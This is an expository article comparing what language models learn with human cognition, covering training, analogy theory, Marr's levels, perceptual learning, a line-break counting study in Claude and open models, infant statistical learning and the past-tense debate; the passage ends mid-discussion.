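# Comparing what language models learn with human cognition

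## What does it mean to compare a language model's learning with human cognition?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers often describe what these models learn in terms borrowed from the psychology of human learning. They compare a model's knowledge to a trained eye, a child's feel for grammar, a hunch, a habit or a memory. Each comparison matches some part of the model with some part of human cognition, and people who disagree about a comparison have often picked different parts.

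### How a model gets its weights

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A large model has billions of weights. Before training, they are typically random, and the output is noise.

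Text enters and leaves the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely is this one to come next? During training, a program feeds the network passages from real documents, checks the probabilities against the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have come out more probable. The size of the error, or loss, is

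loss = −log₂ P(actual next token | the tokens before it)

This quantity is also called surprisal, and it rises as a token becomes less likely. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one quarter has a surprisal of 2 bits.

In *How a model got its weights* (2026), Trott uses the sentence "I like my coffee with cream and ___", where the next word in the document is "sugar". The probabilities below are made up for illustration and assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

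| Stage of training | "the" | "sugar" | "honey" | Surprisal of "sugar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 15.6 bits |
| Word frequencies only | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 13.3 bits |
| Late in training | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.5 bits |

The prediction in the middle row, "the" after "cream and", makes little sense, but real models go through a similar stage. A network that has learned only how common each word is does best by predicting common words. Trott describes work by Tyler Chang and co-authors, who compared fairly small models at many points in training with simple tables of word counts. After about a thousand training steps, the models' predictions were closest to those based on word frequency. Later they were closest to predictions based on the previous word, then on the previous two, three and four words, before the models learned patterns that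 no such table captures.

Developers repeat this procedure over trillions of words of text and code in a stage called pretraining. The result, a base model, continues a text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then adjusts the same weights. Developers typically start with examples of good answers to prompts, then use people's rankings of the model's own answers. Many now also train models on mathematics or programming tasks where a computer can check the result.

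When somebody uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed, but the context, which is the text the model receives as input, can change. If the sentence "My doctor has told me to give up sugar" comes before the coffee example, the probability of "sugar" might drop from 0.70 to 0.10 while the probability of "cinnamon" rises. The model's own output also becomes part of the context. To write a reply, the system picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

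A context can even define a whole task. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, gave people and models puzzles of this kind: if "horse" goes with four asterisks, "cat" with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks, what goes with "human"? The answer is two asterisks, because the symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal and the number of symbols shows how many legs it has. A model that answers correctly has found this rule in the context alone, which researchers call in-context learning. It also needs to know facts such as how many legs a horse has, which it can only have learned in training. This is called in-weights learning.

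### What the training procedure leaves out

A developer can write down every step of this training procedure as code, but the code does not show how the billions of adjusted weights produce a prediction. For example, the training text contains thousands of chess transcripts, so a model can learn to continue a game with plausible moves. It might do so by recalling whole games, by using patterns in which moves tend to follow which, or by keeping track of where the pieces are. Each of these methods would lower the loss on chess transcripts to some extent. The slogan that models "only predict tokens" describes the training objective and leaves open which method a model uses.

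A language model's training data and objective do not fully determine what it learns. Trott reports an experiment by Fehlauer and colleagues with models that were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The models' predictions became more similar early on, then diverged, and then slowly converged again, though the smaller models converged much less in this last phase.

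The AI company Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that the strategies its models learn in training are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Outsiders have even less to go on, because many leading companies release neither weights nor training data, which leaves only the models' behaviour to study. In *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out that this is new to computer scientists but familiar to cognitive scientists, who have spent about seventy years inferring mental processes from behaviour. Researchers therefore borrow from psychology, which has experiments for finding out what a system has learned when nobody can look it up, and ways to describe the results.

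### What an analogy claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the standard form of an argument from analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature. This makes it plausible, but never certain, that the target has the same feature or a similar one. Here the source is human cognition and the target is the language model.

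The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), built on terms from John Maynard Keynes to supply the vocabulary that most later writers use for analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* summarises her example, in which physicists picture a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. Billiard balls and gas molecules both have mass, and the properties they share make up the positive analogy. Billiard balls have colours and molecules do not, so colour belongs to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers properties nobody has yet sorted into either group, such as whether molecules scatter off one another as balls of a certain size would. Analogies are useful to scientists because of this last group, which gives them properties to test next.

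In comparing a language model with a person who learns from exposure, we might start with the positive analogies, or known similarities. Both improve gradually with examples and become sensitive to regularities that no teacher spelled out. The negative analogies, or known differences, include that the model has read vastly more text than any person could, and that its weights stop changing once people start to use it, whereas the person goes on learning. Whether the two have trouble with the same problems is neutral, meaning unknown, until someone runs the experiment. Saying only that models "learn like us", or that they do not, leaves out these distinctions.

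A long list of shared properties does not by itself make an analogy strong. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life, since they too orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Hesse responded to arguments like Reid's by also considering how properties are related within each domain. Having a moon counts in favour of life on Mars only if having a moon has something to do with life on Earth. Likewise, people and models both learn from repetition, but this supports a prediction about the models' errors only if repetition causes errors of that kind in people.

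A model's early success can also mislead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* recounts that Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen, but neutral analogies turned out negative once physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron. Because some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks, they searched for years for musical harmonics in the light atoms emit. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way.

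Philosophers disagree about how strongly a good analogy supports a conclusion. Hesse thought that a likeness in observable properties could make the conclusion more probable. Paul Bartha argues that the likeness is already known, so pointing to it adds no evidence and can at most show that a hypothesis deserves a test. Bartha's stricter view hardly limits research on language models. Experiments on them are easy compared with experiments on atoms in 1890, so researchers seldom have a good reason to stop at the analogy.

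### Levels at which two systems can match

"Alike" is also ambiguous in a way that Hesse's terms do not resolve. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that to understand an information-processing device completely, we have to describe it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example. The computational level covers what problem the device solves and why that problem is the right one. The register adds because shoppers expect buying nothing to cost nothing and the order of the goods to make no difference, and addition fits both expectations. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and how the device represents its inputs and outputs. For example, the register might represent numbers as ordinary decimal numerals and add them from the right with a carry. The implementation level covers the physical parts.

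Marr compares the cash register to a child who adds column by column and carries. The child may be following the same algorithm as the register, with nerve cells in place of transistors. If a second child counts on her fingers instead, she gets the same totals and so matches the register at the level of computation, but her procedure is different, even though she and the first child share the same biology.

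An outside observer can't tell which method is being used from correct answers, since all three produce them. Errors are more useful, because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. The child who carries will sometimes forget to and be wrong by ten, while the finger-counter is more likely to be off by one.

Ku and colleagues place a language model's training objective at the level of computation, its procedures and representations at the level of the algorithm, and its artificial neurons and circuits at the level of implementation. They read some error patterns as evidence that models match people at the level of the algorithm. For instance, models that take in both images and text mix up the features of several objects in a scene, much as a person who glimpses a red square and a blue circle may report a red circle. We would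 expect this mistake from a system that processes several objects at once and reuses the same features to represent them.

The results for the animal puzzles were more mixed. The best models that Musker and colleagues tested solved them about as often as people did. In a companion set of puzzles about related words, however, the models were more sensitive than people to the order of the examples, and they struggled when the researchers added an irrelevant line. The researchers concluded that the models offer a "how-possibly" explanation of human analogy-making, meaning one way a system could make analogies, but probably not the way people do. Newer models may no longer struggle with an irrelevant line, but better scores alone would only strengthen the match at the level of computation.

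Marr's scheme fits language models imperfectly. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls it a "leaky abstraction" because researchers have to choose where one level stops and the next begins, and defend that choice. When a model adds two numbers, the problem it solves could be described as addition or as predicting the text that would follow. Marr could infer the purpose of a cash register from the rules of shopping, but a language model has no such single purpose because it is trained on one objective in pretraining and others in post-training. A comparison with people can look strong or weak depending on which objective the researcher picks.

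### Competence and performance

A model that gets a question wrong may lack the relevant ability, or it may have the ability and fail to show it. Cognitive scientists call what a system knows or can do its competence, and what it does on a given occasion its performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. For example, when a native speaker makes a slip and says "I swimmed yesterday", nobody concludes that the speaker doesn't know the verb.

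The distinction has changed what psychologists believe about other minds. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but that may be because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants objects floating in mid-air without support, the infants stared at them for longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected things to fall. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but this might have been only because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone takes this as better evidence of a real gap in competence than the failure to speak, because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

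A language model's performance can overstate or understate its competence. Millière and Buckner note that a model may score well without competence, either because its training text included the test questions or close copies of them, or because some superficial cue happens to correlate with the right answers. A model may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. For example, a model that has to give the result of a long multiplication without writing out intermediate steps is in roughly the position of a person without pencil and paper.

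Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) report that several philosophers connect the distinction between competence and performance with Marr's levels. They take the computational level to describe an idealised competence and the other two levels to describe actual performance. On this reading, we can say that a model has a human-like competence without yet saying how it works.

The distinction is easy to abuse because it can be used to explain away any result. An admirer can blame every failure on performance, and a sceptic can attribute every success to a lucky cue. The studies of infants and of Nim avoid this problem because the researchers identified a particular obstacle, removed it and tested again. Claims about what a model "really" knows should be tested in the same way.

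### The comparisons researchers have proposed

Each comparison in the table picks out a different part of the model or of its training, and so leads to different expectations.

| Human phenomenon | Part of the model | What the comparison would lead one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual learning: practice or exposure changes what a person can tell apart | Changes to the weights in training | Fine distinctions on familiar material, with patchy transfer to unfamiliar material |
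| Implicit learning: picking up regularities, such as those of a language, without being able to state them | Regularities stored in the weights during pretraining | Correct use of patterns that the model cannot correctly explain |
| Fast and slow thinking (System 1 and System 2) | An immediate answer, as against intermediate text written before the answer | Tempting wrong answers when the model replies at once, and fewer of them when it works through the steps |
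| Habit and attention: a practised response competes with a current goal | Tendencies in the weights, as against instructions in the context | Lapses into the common response when an instruction calls for a rare one |
| Long-term and working memory | The weights, as against the context | Durable general knowledge, with a temporary and less reliable hold on the details of a long text |
| Evolution and cultural inheritance | Pretraining as a whole | A finished base model that resembles a newborn or an heir to a culture more than a person who has studied, so that counting its training text against a child's experience is misleading |

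## Is training a language model like perceptual learning?

People get better at perceiving things with practice, which psychologists call perceptual learning. For example, parents learn to tell their identical twins apart, and some wine experts learn to taste whether a glass of Madeira came from the upper or lower half of the bottle. A language model also improves through exposure to many examples, so we might think of pretraining as perceptual learning for text.

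### What changes when people learn to perceive

The psychologist Eleanor Gibson defined perceptual learning in 1963 as a "relatively permanent and consistent change in the perception of a stimulus array" that follows practice or experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) explains what each part of this definition excludes. After people stare at a waterfall, the rocks beside it appear to move, but only for a few seconds. Cataract surgery changes perception permanently, but not through practice. A concertgoer who learns that a movement is a scherzo gains a belief, but the music may sound the same as before.

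Eleanor Gibson and her husband James disagreed with many psychologists of their time about what such learning involves. *Perceptual Learning* (Gibson and Gibson, 1955) contrasts two views, enrichment and differentiation. On the enrichment view, the senses provide little information, and people learn by adding memories and inferences to it. On the differentiation view, which the Gibsons defended, the light or sound already contains the information, and people learn to pick up more of it. On this view, the wine expert tastes something that was in the glass all along. In one of the Gibsons' experiments, people who practised identifying scribbles got better at telling them apart, although nobody told them whether they were right.

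Later researchers looked for the mechanisms behind these changes. Goldstone (1998), in *Perceptual Learning*, defined perceptual learning as long-lasting changes to a perceptual system that the environment causes and that help an organism respond to that environment. He grouped the evidence under four mechanisms:

- **Attention weighting.** People come to give more weight to features that matter for a task. In one experiment, participants learned to sort squares by one property and ignore another. Afterwards they were better at noticing differences in the property that had mattered, especially near the boundary between the two categories.
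- **Imprinting.** People develop detectors for things they meet repeatedly. After several hours of judging how many dots were on a screen, participants were as quick with eleven dots as with six, but only when the dots formed an arrangement from the training.
- **Differentiation.** Things that once seemed the same come apart. Japanese speakers can learn to hear the difference between English "r" and "l", which their own language does not use.
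- **Unitization.** Several parts become a single unit. Practised readers take in a familiar word as a whole, and dog experts, unlike other people, find it much harder to recognise breeds when the pictures are upside down.

These mechanisms also operate in skilled work. Kellman and Massey (2013) argue that people can become attuned to the important features and relations in almost any complex domain. The Kellman Lab's *Perceptual Learning* distinguishes discovery, in which learners find the information that matters, from fluency, in which they extract it faster and with less effort. This learning can be selective. Goldstone describes a study in which more expert radiologists remembered abnormal chest X-rays better than less expert ones did, but normal X-rays worse.

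Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar gave college students a short page of instructions about differences in shape between male and female day-old chicks, and the students then sorted photographs of chicks by sex nearly as well as professional poultry sorters. This result weakens the sorters' case as a favourite example of experts who see a difference they cannot explain. Goldstone leaves open whether the instructions changed what the students saw or only told them which visible features to use.

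### How the marks of perceptual learning fit pretraining

Perceptual learning tends to be slow, to depend more on exposure than on teaching, to be hard to explain in words, and to transfer poorly beyond the material people practised on. Pretraining shares some of these features more than others.

Training a language model resembles perceptual learning in that both are usually slow. Training shifts a model's weights by tiny amounts over trillions of words. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most computational models of human perceptual learning are neural networks, because their gradual weight changes match the slow course of learning in people. Human perceptual learning can also be fast, since seeing an item just once can make it easier to identify weeks later.

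Pretraining partly resembles perceptual learning in its reliance on exposure. A National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir describes Eleanor Gibson's early theory that perceptual learning needs no external reinforcement. Pretraining also needs no teacher to label the text, but the model is corrected against the text after every prediction, which is more help than the Gibsons gave the people they showed scribbles to. Post-training is even less like mere exposure because it uses example answers and human rankings.

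Language models loosely share the perceptual expert's difficulty in explaining what they have learned. What a model learns in pretraining is stored in its weights, and the training objective doesn't require the model to be able to describe it. But the study of chick sorting gives a reason not to assume that this difficulty is inherent in the knowledge, since an outsider may be able to write down what the expert cannot.

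The last mark, specificity, is the least certain. People who practise judging whether one short line is offset from another often show no improvement when the lines change from horizontal to vertical or fall on a different part of the eye. More varied practice usually transfers better. Japanese speakers who learned "r" and "l" by hearing many people say the sounds in natural words could apply what they had learned to new words. The human evidence could therefore support a prediction that models will learn narrow skills or, because pretraining text is extremely varied, a prediction that their skills will transfer broadly.

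This mapping is not an established theory of language models. Psychologists have mostly made the comparison in the other direction, using small neural networks to model human perception. Goldstone, for example, describes networks trained on unlabeled photographs of natural scenes that developed detectors for slanted line segments, much like cells in the visual cortex. The AI researcher François Chollet has likened deep learning in general to perception and intuition. The most detailed case for talking about perception in a language model comes from a study of a single task.

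### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line

Lines in source code, old emails and court rulings often break at a fixed width, and a language model has to predict those breaks along with the words. A person writing a birthday card can see the edge of the card approaching, but the model receives only a list of integers, one per token, that don't show how many characters each token contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, predicts the line breaks.

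Their main example is a passage with lines of at most 50 characters. The passage stops after the word "called", 42 characters into a line, and the next word should be "aluminum". The model never receives the number 50 and has to work it out from the earlier lines. The calculation it needs is

characters remaining = line width − characters so far = 50 − 42 = 8

A space, the word "aluminum" and a full stop take up ten characters. They do not fit on the line, so the right prediction is a line break, and the model gave it a probability of 0.79.

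**Counting the characters.** The network's internal numbers for each token include information about the token's length. Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, combine these lengths into a running count of the characters in the line. Each important head multiplies a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, then corrects this estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. For the first four tokens or so of a line, one head attends only to the last line break and contributes an estimate of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Other heads cover other stretches of the line. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

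**Storing the count.** Gurnee and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the network's internal activity. It recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985. They also found ten "features", or recurring patterns of activity, that each respond to a range of counts. This arrangement is more complicated than the position along a straight line that the probe's result could suggest. At the word "called", one feature that covers roughly 35 to 55 characters is active together with another that covers 45 to 65.

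When the researchers averaged the network's activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance, though such a network has thousands. A curve is a sensible compromise between a straight line, on which 150 counts would either crowd together or require enormous numbers at the far end, and a separate dimension for every count, which would use up much of the network's capacity. The stored count is approximate. Another set of probes, trained to pick out the exact count at an early layer, was typically off by about five characters.

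The model compares its count of the characters in the current line with the line width. The token for each line break carries a similar record of how long the line before it was. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, in effect rotate the curves representing the count and the width relative to each other, so that a count matches most strongly with widths slightly larger than itself. A strong match therefore means that the line is nearly full. One such head could not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, but several heads with different offsets can when their outputs are added together.

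**Checking the next word.** Later in the network, the model combines its estimate of the remaining space with its prediction of the next word. In the example, a feature that favours "aluminum" and a feature that signals the approaching end of the line both feed into a third feature, which becomes active only when the next word is too long to fit and raises the probability of a line break. The network represents the word's length and the remaining space in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues tried such a boundary on real text, it separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

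A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also intervened. When they erased the dimensions that hold the character count, the model's predictions got much worse at line breaks and hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break. Changing only the six dimensions was enough. These experiments are the strongest part of the study because they show that the model relies on the count.

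Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, which are neurons that fire when a mouse is at a particular spot, and the features for remaining space to boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. They also note that the features cover wider ranges as the count goes up, just as people and animals represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. In Goldstone's terms, the closest match may be topological imprinting, in which a learner acquires an ordered arrangement of detectors as well as the detectors themselves. These similarities don't show that training produced the arrangement in the way that experience changes a brain, because Gurnee and colleagues studied the model only after it was trained.

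### Illusions in text

People misjudge the length of a line when arrowheads at its ends point inwards or outwards. Gurnee and colleagues used their findings about the counting mechanism to build a similar illusion for Claude. They had noticed that some of the attention heads that normally connect one line break with the previous one also respond to the characters "@@". These characters are a separator in programmers' records of changes to code, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break.

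The researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" passage, where it meant nothing, while keeping the line length the same. The heads now drew partly on the mark, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. To check whether any odd insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break moderately but left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those were marks that appear in code. The "@@" mark also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly to compare the lengths of two lines.

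The researchers suggest that here, as in a human visual illusion, a cue that is normally useful gets applied where it does not belong, but they do not claim that the two work the same way. Human perceptual learning can also cause errors of this general kind. Goldstone cites a study in which experience with spoken words made people worse at judging whether they had heard pure noise or noise mixed with speech. In Shiffrin and Schneider's search experiments, letters that had been targets kept capturing people's attention after the task required ignoring them. The comparison was useful here because it pointed to a kind of error that ordinary tests of line breaking would probably have missed.

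### Do other models learn the same thing?

Other researchers cannot repeat the study on Claude, so they have looked for the mechanism in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a line break where one belonged. It also trained probes to read the character count from each layer.

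| Model | Layer where the probe did best | R² of the probe | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 12–20%, depending on size |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 78% |

The signal was weaker than in Claude and appeared later in the network, never in the first two layers. Size did not explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 model got 20% of the line breaks right and the much smaller Pythia-410m got 64%. T-Tech's researchers attribute the differences mainly to the training text and how much formatted material it contained. That would fit the comparison with perceptual learning, in which people become sensitive to what their surroundings contain. But the model families differ in other ways too, and the researchers did not test the explanation by training the same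 network on different text. The probe also did about equally well on both Pythia models, yet the larger one predicted line breaks far more often, so a readable count is not enough for a model to predict them well.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) went further in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They found the clearest count at layer 5 (R² = 0.86) and a three-dimensional helix that captured 96.8% of the variance in the average activity. Erasing those three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors, while erasing three random ones had almost no effect. So at least one other model has a version of the mechanism and depends on it too.

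Llama was not very good at the task, however, missing the right position by 13.5 characters on average. It did worse on wide lines and when it had seen only a few earlier lines. Todd and colleagues suggest that rarely seen values may have the most distorted representations, which is roughly what we would expect from learning by exposure. They then trained the model further in two ways. Ordinary training on line breaks cut the average error to 4.6 characters. Training that only pushed the internal counts towards a perfect helix, without checking the predicted line breaks, cut it to 7.3.

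The second result resembles the claim that better perception leads to better performance. But in a follow-up, when the researchers copied just the tidied-up helix into the original model, the error fell only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9. The extra training must also have changed something else that affects performance.

The experiment also bears on how specific the learning was. Both kinds of extra training used lines of text up to 150 characters long, and the tests went up to 300, but the model improved in at least 95% of the combinations of line width and number of earlier lines. Its learning was much less specific than that of a person who practises on horizontal lines and gains nothing on vertical ones.

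Other work suggests that transfer within models is real but uneven. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a mechanism that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses to write sentences of a fixed length. It compares the current position with a target and estimates how much is left, using the same geometric pattern that earlier work found in Claude. The model also uses this mechanism for other tasks, such as formatting tables and ending a DNA sequence at the right place. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested four other quantities, including the depth of nested brackets and the indentation of code. In the Gemma and Qwen models they studied, a neat curve with place-cell-like features appeared when the model could work out the quantity from individual tokens nearby. The representations were messier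 when the model had to combine information from several positions or infer the quantity from meaning.

### Colours and musical notes without eyes or ears

Counting characters is specific to text, but other studies examine whether models trained on text also represent what people see, hear and taste. Earlier work showed that models' answers about colours and musical notes can reproduce the colour wheel and the spiral in which people arrange pitches. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked for the same structures in the internal representations of four open models.

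They gave each model short prompts such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A", where the code stands for a dark red. At every layer they measured how similar the network's activity was for each pair of colours, and compared this with how similar people judged the colours to look. They did the same for musical notes and tastes, and compared the models' representations of emotions with human ratings of emotion words. The early layers showed little structure. In the middle layers the colours formed a ring and the notes formed a smooth arc, and these shapes generally weakened in the later layers. The match with human ratings lasted through more layers for emotions, and the match for tastes was noisy.

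Singh and Chopra warn that a ring of colours, which is an arrangement of similarities, is not evidence of human-like perception. Part of the structure comes from the prompts. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, and the prompts for notes gave their frequency in hertz, so a model could put neighbouring notes side by side by comparing the numbers. The rest presumably comes from what people have written about colours and sounds. If so, the model has learned about human perception from descriptions, as a person born blind may know that orange is closer to red than to blue.

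### Perceiving text and knowing things

A language model has no senses, but Gurnee and colleagues treat tokens as its sensory input. They suggest thinking of its early layers as perception, because those layers work out basic properties of the text that later layers use. Psychologists also count a change as perceptual partly because it happens early. Experience can alter a person's brain activity within 170 milliseconds of seeing something, for example. By this standard, Claude's character count is a good candidate for perceptual learning, and a better one than the ring of colours in the middle layers.

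Philosophers disagree about whether early processing and better performance are enough for perceptual learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts psychologists who define it by improved performance with philosophers such as Kevin Connolly and Adrienne Prettyman, who argue that what the experience is like must also change. A language model can improve its performance, but whether it could meet the further condition depends on whether it has any experience, which measurements of line breaks cannot establish.

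Human perceptual learning also has a different starting point, because it adjusts a system that already works. According to Philip Kellman and Patrick Garrigan, research on infants shows that basic abilities such as perceiving objects, faces and three-dimensional space arise mainly from innate or early-maturing mechanisms. A language model starts from random weights, so pretraining has to both build and refine whatever perception the model has.

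The comparison is weakest for facts. A model that completes "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima" gets the answer from its weights, not from something in those five words that a less experienced reader would overlook. This makes it a case of enrichment in the Gibsons' sense. Even the line-breaking task involves some enrichment. The integer for a token does not contain the token's length, so the model must have stored the lengths during training to be able to add them up. Predicting that "aluminum" comes next draws on a more familiar kind of stored knowledge.

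Philosophers make a related distinction between learning to perceive and learning based on perception. Someone who looks at a table and learns that there is a cup on it has used perception without changing how they perceive. Much of what a model learns from its training text, such as the capital of Peru, looks more like learning about the cup. In people, researchers can try to separate the two kinds of learning by asking whether the senses or the beliefs have changed. A language model has no ready-made division between senses and beliefs, since a single training procedure adjusts all the weights together.

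Researchers dispute this division in people too. Goldstone reports Geoffrey Hall's argument that changes in the strength of associations explain many supposed cases of perceptual learning more simply. But Goldstone also argues for keeping the category, because a change early in processing alters the starting point for all later processing. Researchers could test this in a model by training it to make one fine distinction, then checking whether it improves on quite different tasks that depend on the same distinction. The countdown mechanism that Dunefsky and colleagues found in Llama is a shared component that could produce such improvements, though they did not train the model on one task and measure its gains on another.

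## Do language models learn language as rules, statistics or remembered examples?

English speakers turn "happy" into "happiness" and "available" into "availability", though few could explain how they choose the ending. A language model makes the same choices using patterns stored in its weights. Psychologists have three main accounts of how people learn such patterns. People may track how often things occur together, follow rules they cannot put into words, or compare each new case with examples they remember. All three accounts predict "happiness", so researchers look for cases where the predictions differ.

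### How infants find words in a stream of syllables

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words. A baby who hears "pretty baby" has to discover somehow that "pretty" is a word and "tyba" is not. One clue is that a syllable usually predicts the next syllable better inside a word than across a boundary between words. The measure of this is the transitional probability:

P(next syllable | current syllable) = occurrences of the pair ÷ occurrences of the current syllable

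In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether babies can use this clue. A speech synthesizer repeated four invented words, including "bidaku", "padoti" and "golabu", in random order for two minutes, without pauses or changes of stress. Each word came up about 45 times in the 180-word stream. "Da" always followed "bi", so its probability after "bi" was 1. Any of the other three words could follow "bidaku", so "pa" came after "ku" only about 15 times in 45, a probability of one in three. The next syllable's surprisal is therefore 0 bits inside a word and about 1.6 bits at a boundary.

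The babies then heard short test items, each repeated for as long as the baby kept looking at a blinking light. In the first experiment, 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the invented words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in a new order. A second experiment, with another 24 infants, compared the words with "part-words", made from the end of one word and the beginning of another. These infants had heard the part-words in the stream, but less often than the words. They listened for 6.77 seconds to the words and 7.60 seconds to the part-words. The differences are small but statistically significant, and they suggest that the babies found the part-words less familiar.

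A follow-up study, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998), found that infants do use transitional probability. The earlier result had left open the possibility that they only noticed which pairs of syllables were common. Looking back on thirty years of this research in *Statistical learning* (2025), Aslin and Saffran add that learners can also use the frequency of pairs.

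This closely matches the objective of pretraining, since exposure alone makes both the infant and the model better at predicting what comes next. Trott describes how small models pass through a stage in which their predictions resemble a table of word pairs. But saying that a model "learns statistics" explains little because, as Aslin and Saffran point out, any material contains an infinite number of statistics, and a learner needs some way to find the useful ones. Infants also generalise beyond the examples they hear, and tend to do so narrowly after a few examples of a pattern and broadly after many different ones. The theory of statistical learning has to explain what they have learned when they generalise, and rules and remembered examples are two possible answers.

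### Grammars that people learn but cannot state

Reber (1967) asked adults to memorise strings of letters generated by a finite-state grammar. Such a grammar is like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter, where every route from the entrance to the exit spells a grammatical string. Reber told the participants that the strings followed rules only after they had memorised them, and then asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They did better than chance but could not properly explain the rules. Johnson (2020) notes that psychologists have long known from such work that adults can detect patterns they cannot put into words.

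What the participants learned is less clear. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, list three competing explanations: statistical regularities, familiar chunks and abstract rules. If "XXVJ" is grammatical and "XXTJ" is not, someone who remembers often seeing "XXV" but never "XXT" can reject the second string without knowing anything about the grammar as a whole. Judging strings correctly is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model has learned the grammar's rules.

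### The dispute over the English past tense

Children who are told that a man likes to "rick" and asked what he did yesterday will usually answer "ricked". They have never heard this word, so linguists took the answer as evidence of a rule that adds "-ed". David Rumelhart and James McClelland challenged this idea with a small neural network that linked the sounds of verbs to the sounds of their past tenses. The network contained no rules. It used the same connections for regular and irregular verbs, and it treated a new verb like the verbs it resembled. Steven Pinker and colleagues defended a compromise in which people have both a rule and a memory for exceptions. Speakers who remember "went" use it, and they apply the rule when they don't remember a past tense.

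In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson compare the predictions of two accounts. Pinker's past-tense rule should appear suddenly, apply to all verbs alike and depend on a separate mechanism from the exceptions. A neural network should learn gradually, respond to the sound and meaning of each verb, and use the same mechanism for regular verbs and exceptions.

Pinker's colleagues reported that a boy called Adam went from marking none of his regular past tenses to marking all of them within three months. But the 100% figure was based on only eight observations, and a reanalysis found that Adam and two other children improved over about a year. Meaning also affects which past tense people choose. When adults read an invented verb, "frink", in a context that suggested drinking, they typically chose "frank" as its past tense. They were more likely to choose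 "frinked" when the context suggested blinking.

The evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. One patient produced the right past tense for 69% of irregular verbs but only 20% of regular ones, as if the patient had lost the rule but still remembered the irregular forms. McClelland and Patterson reply that the regular forms in that test ended in longer clusters of consonants, which may have made them harder to say.

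Pinker's side has good examples too. People say someone "rang" a bell but an army "ringed" a city, so a verb's past tense cannot depend on its sound alone. The early network also produced some strange forms for unfamiliar verbs, such as "membled" for "mail".

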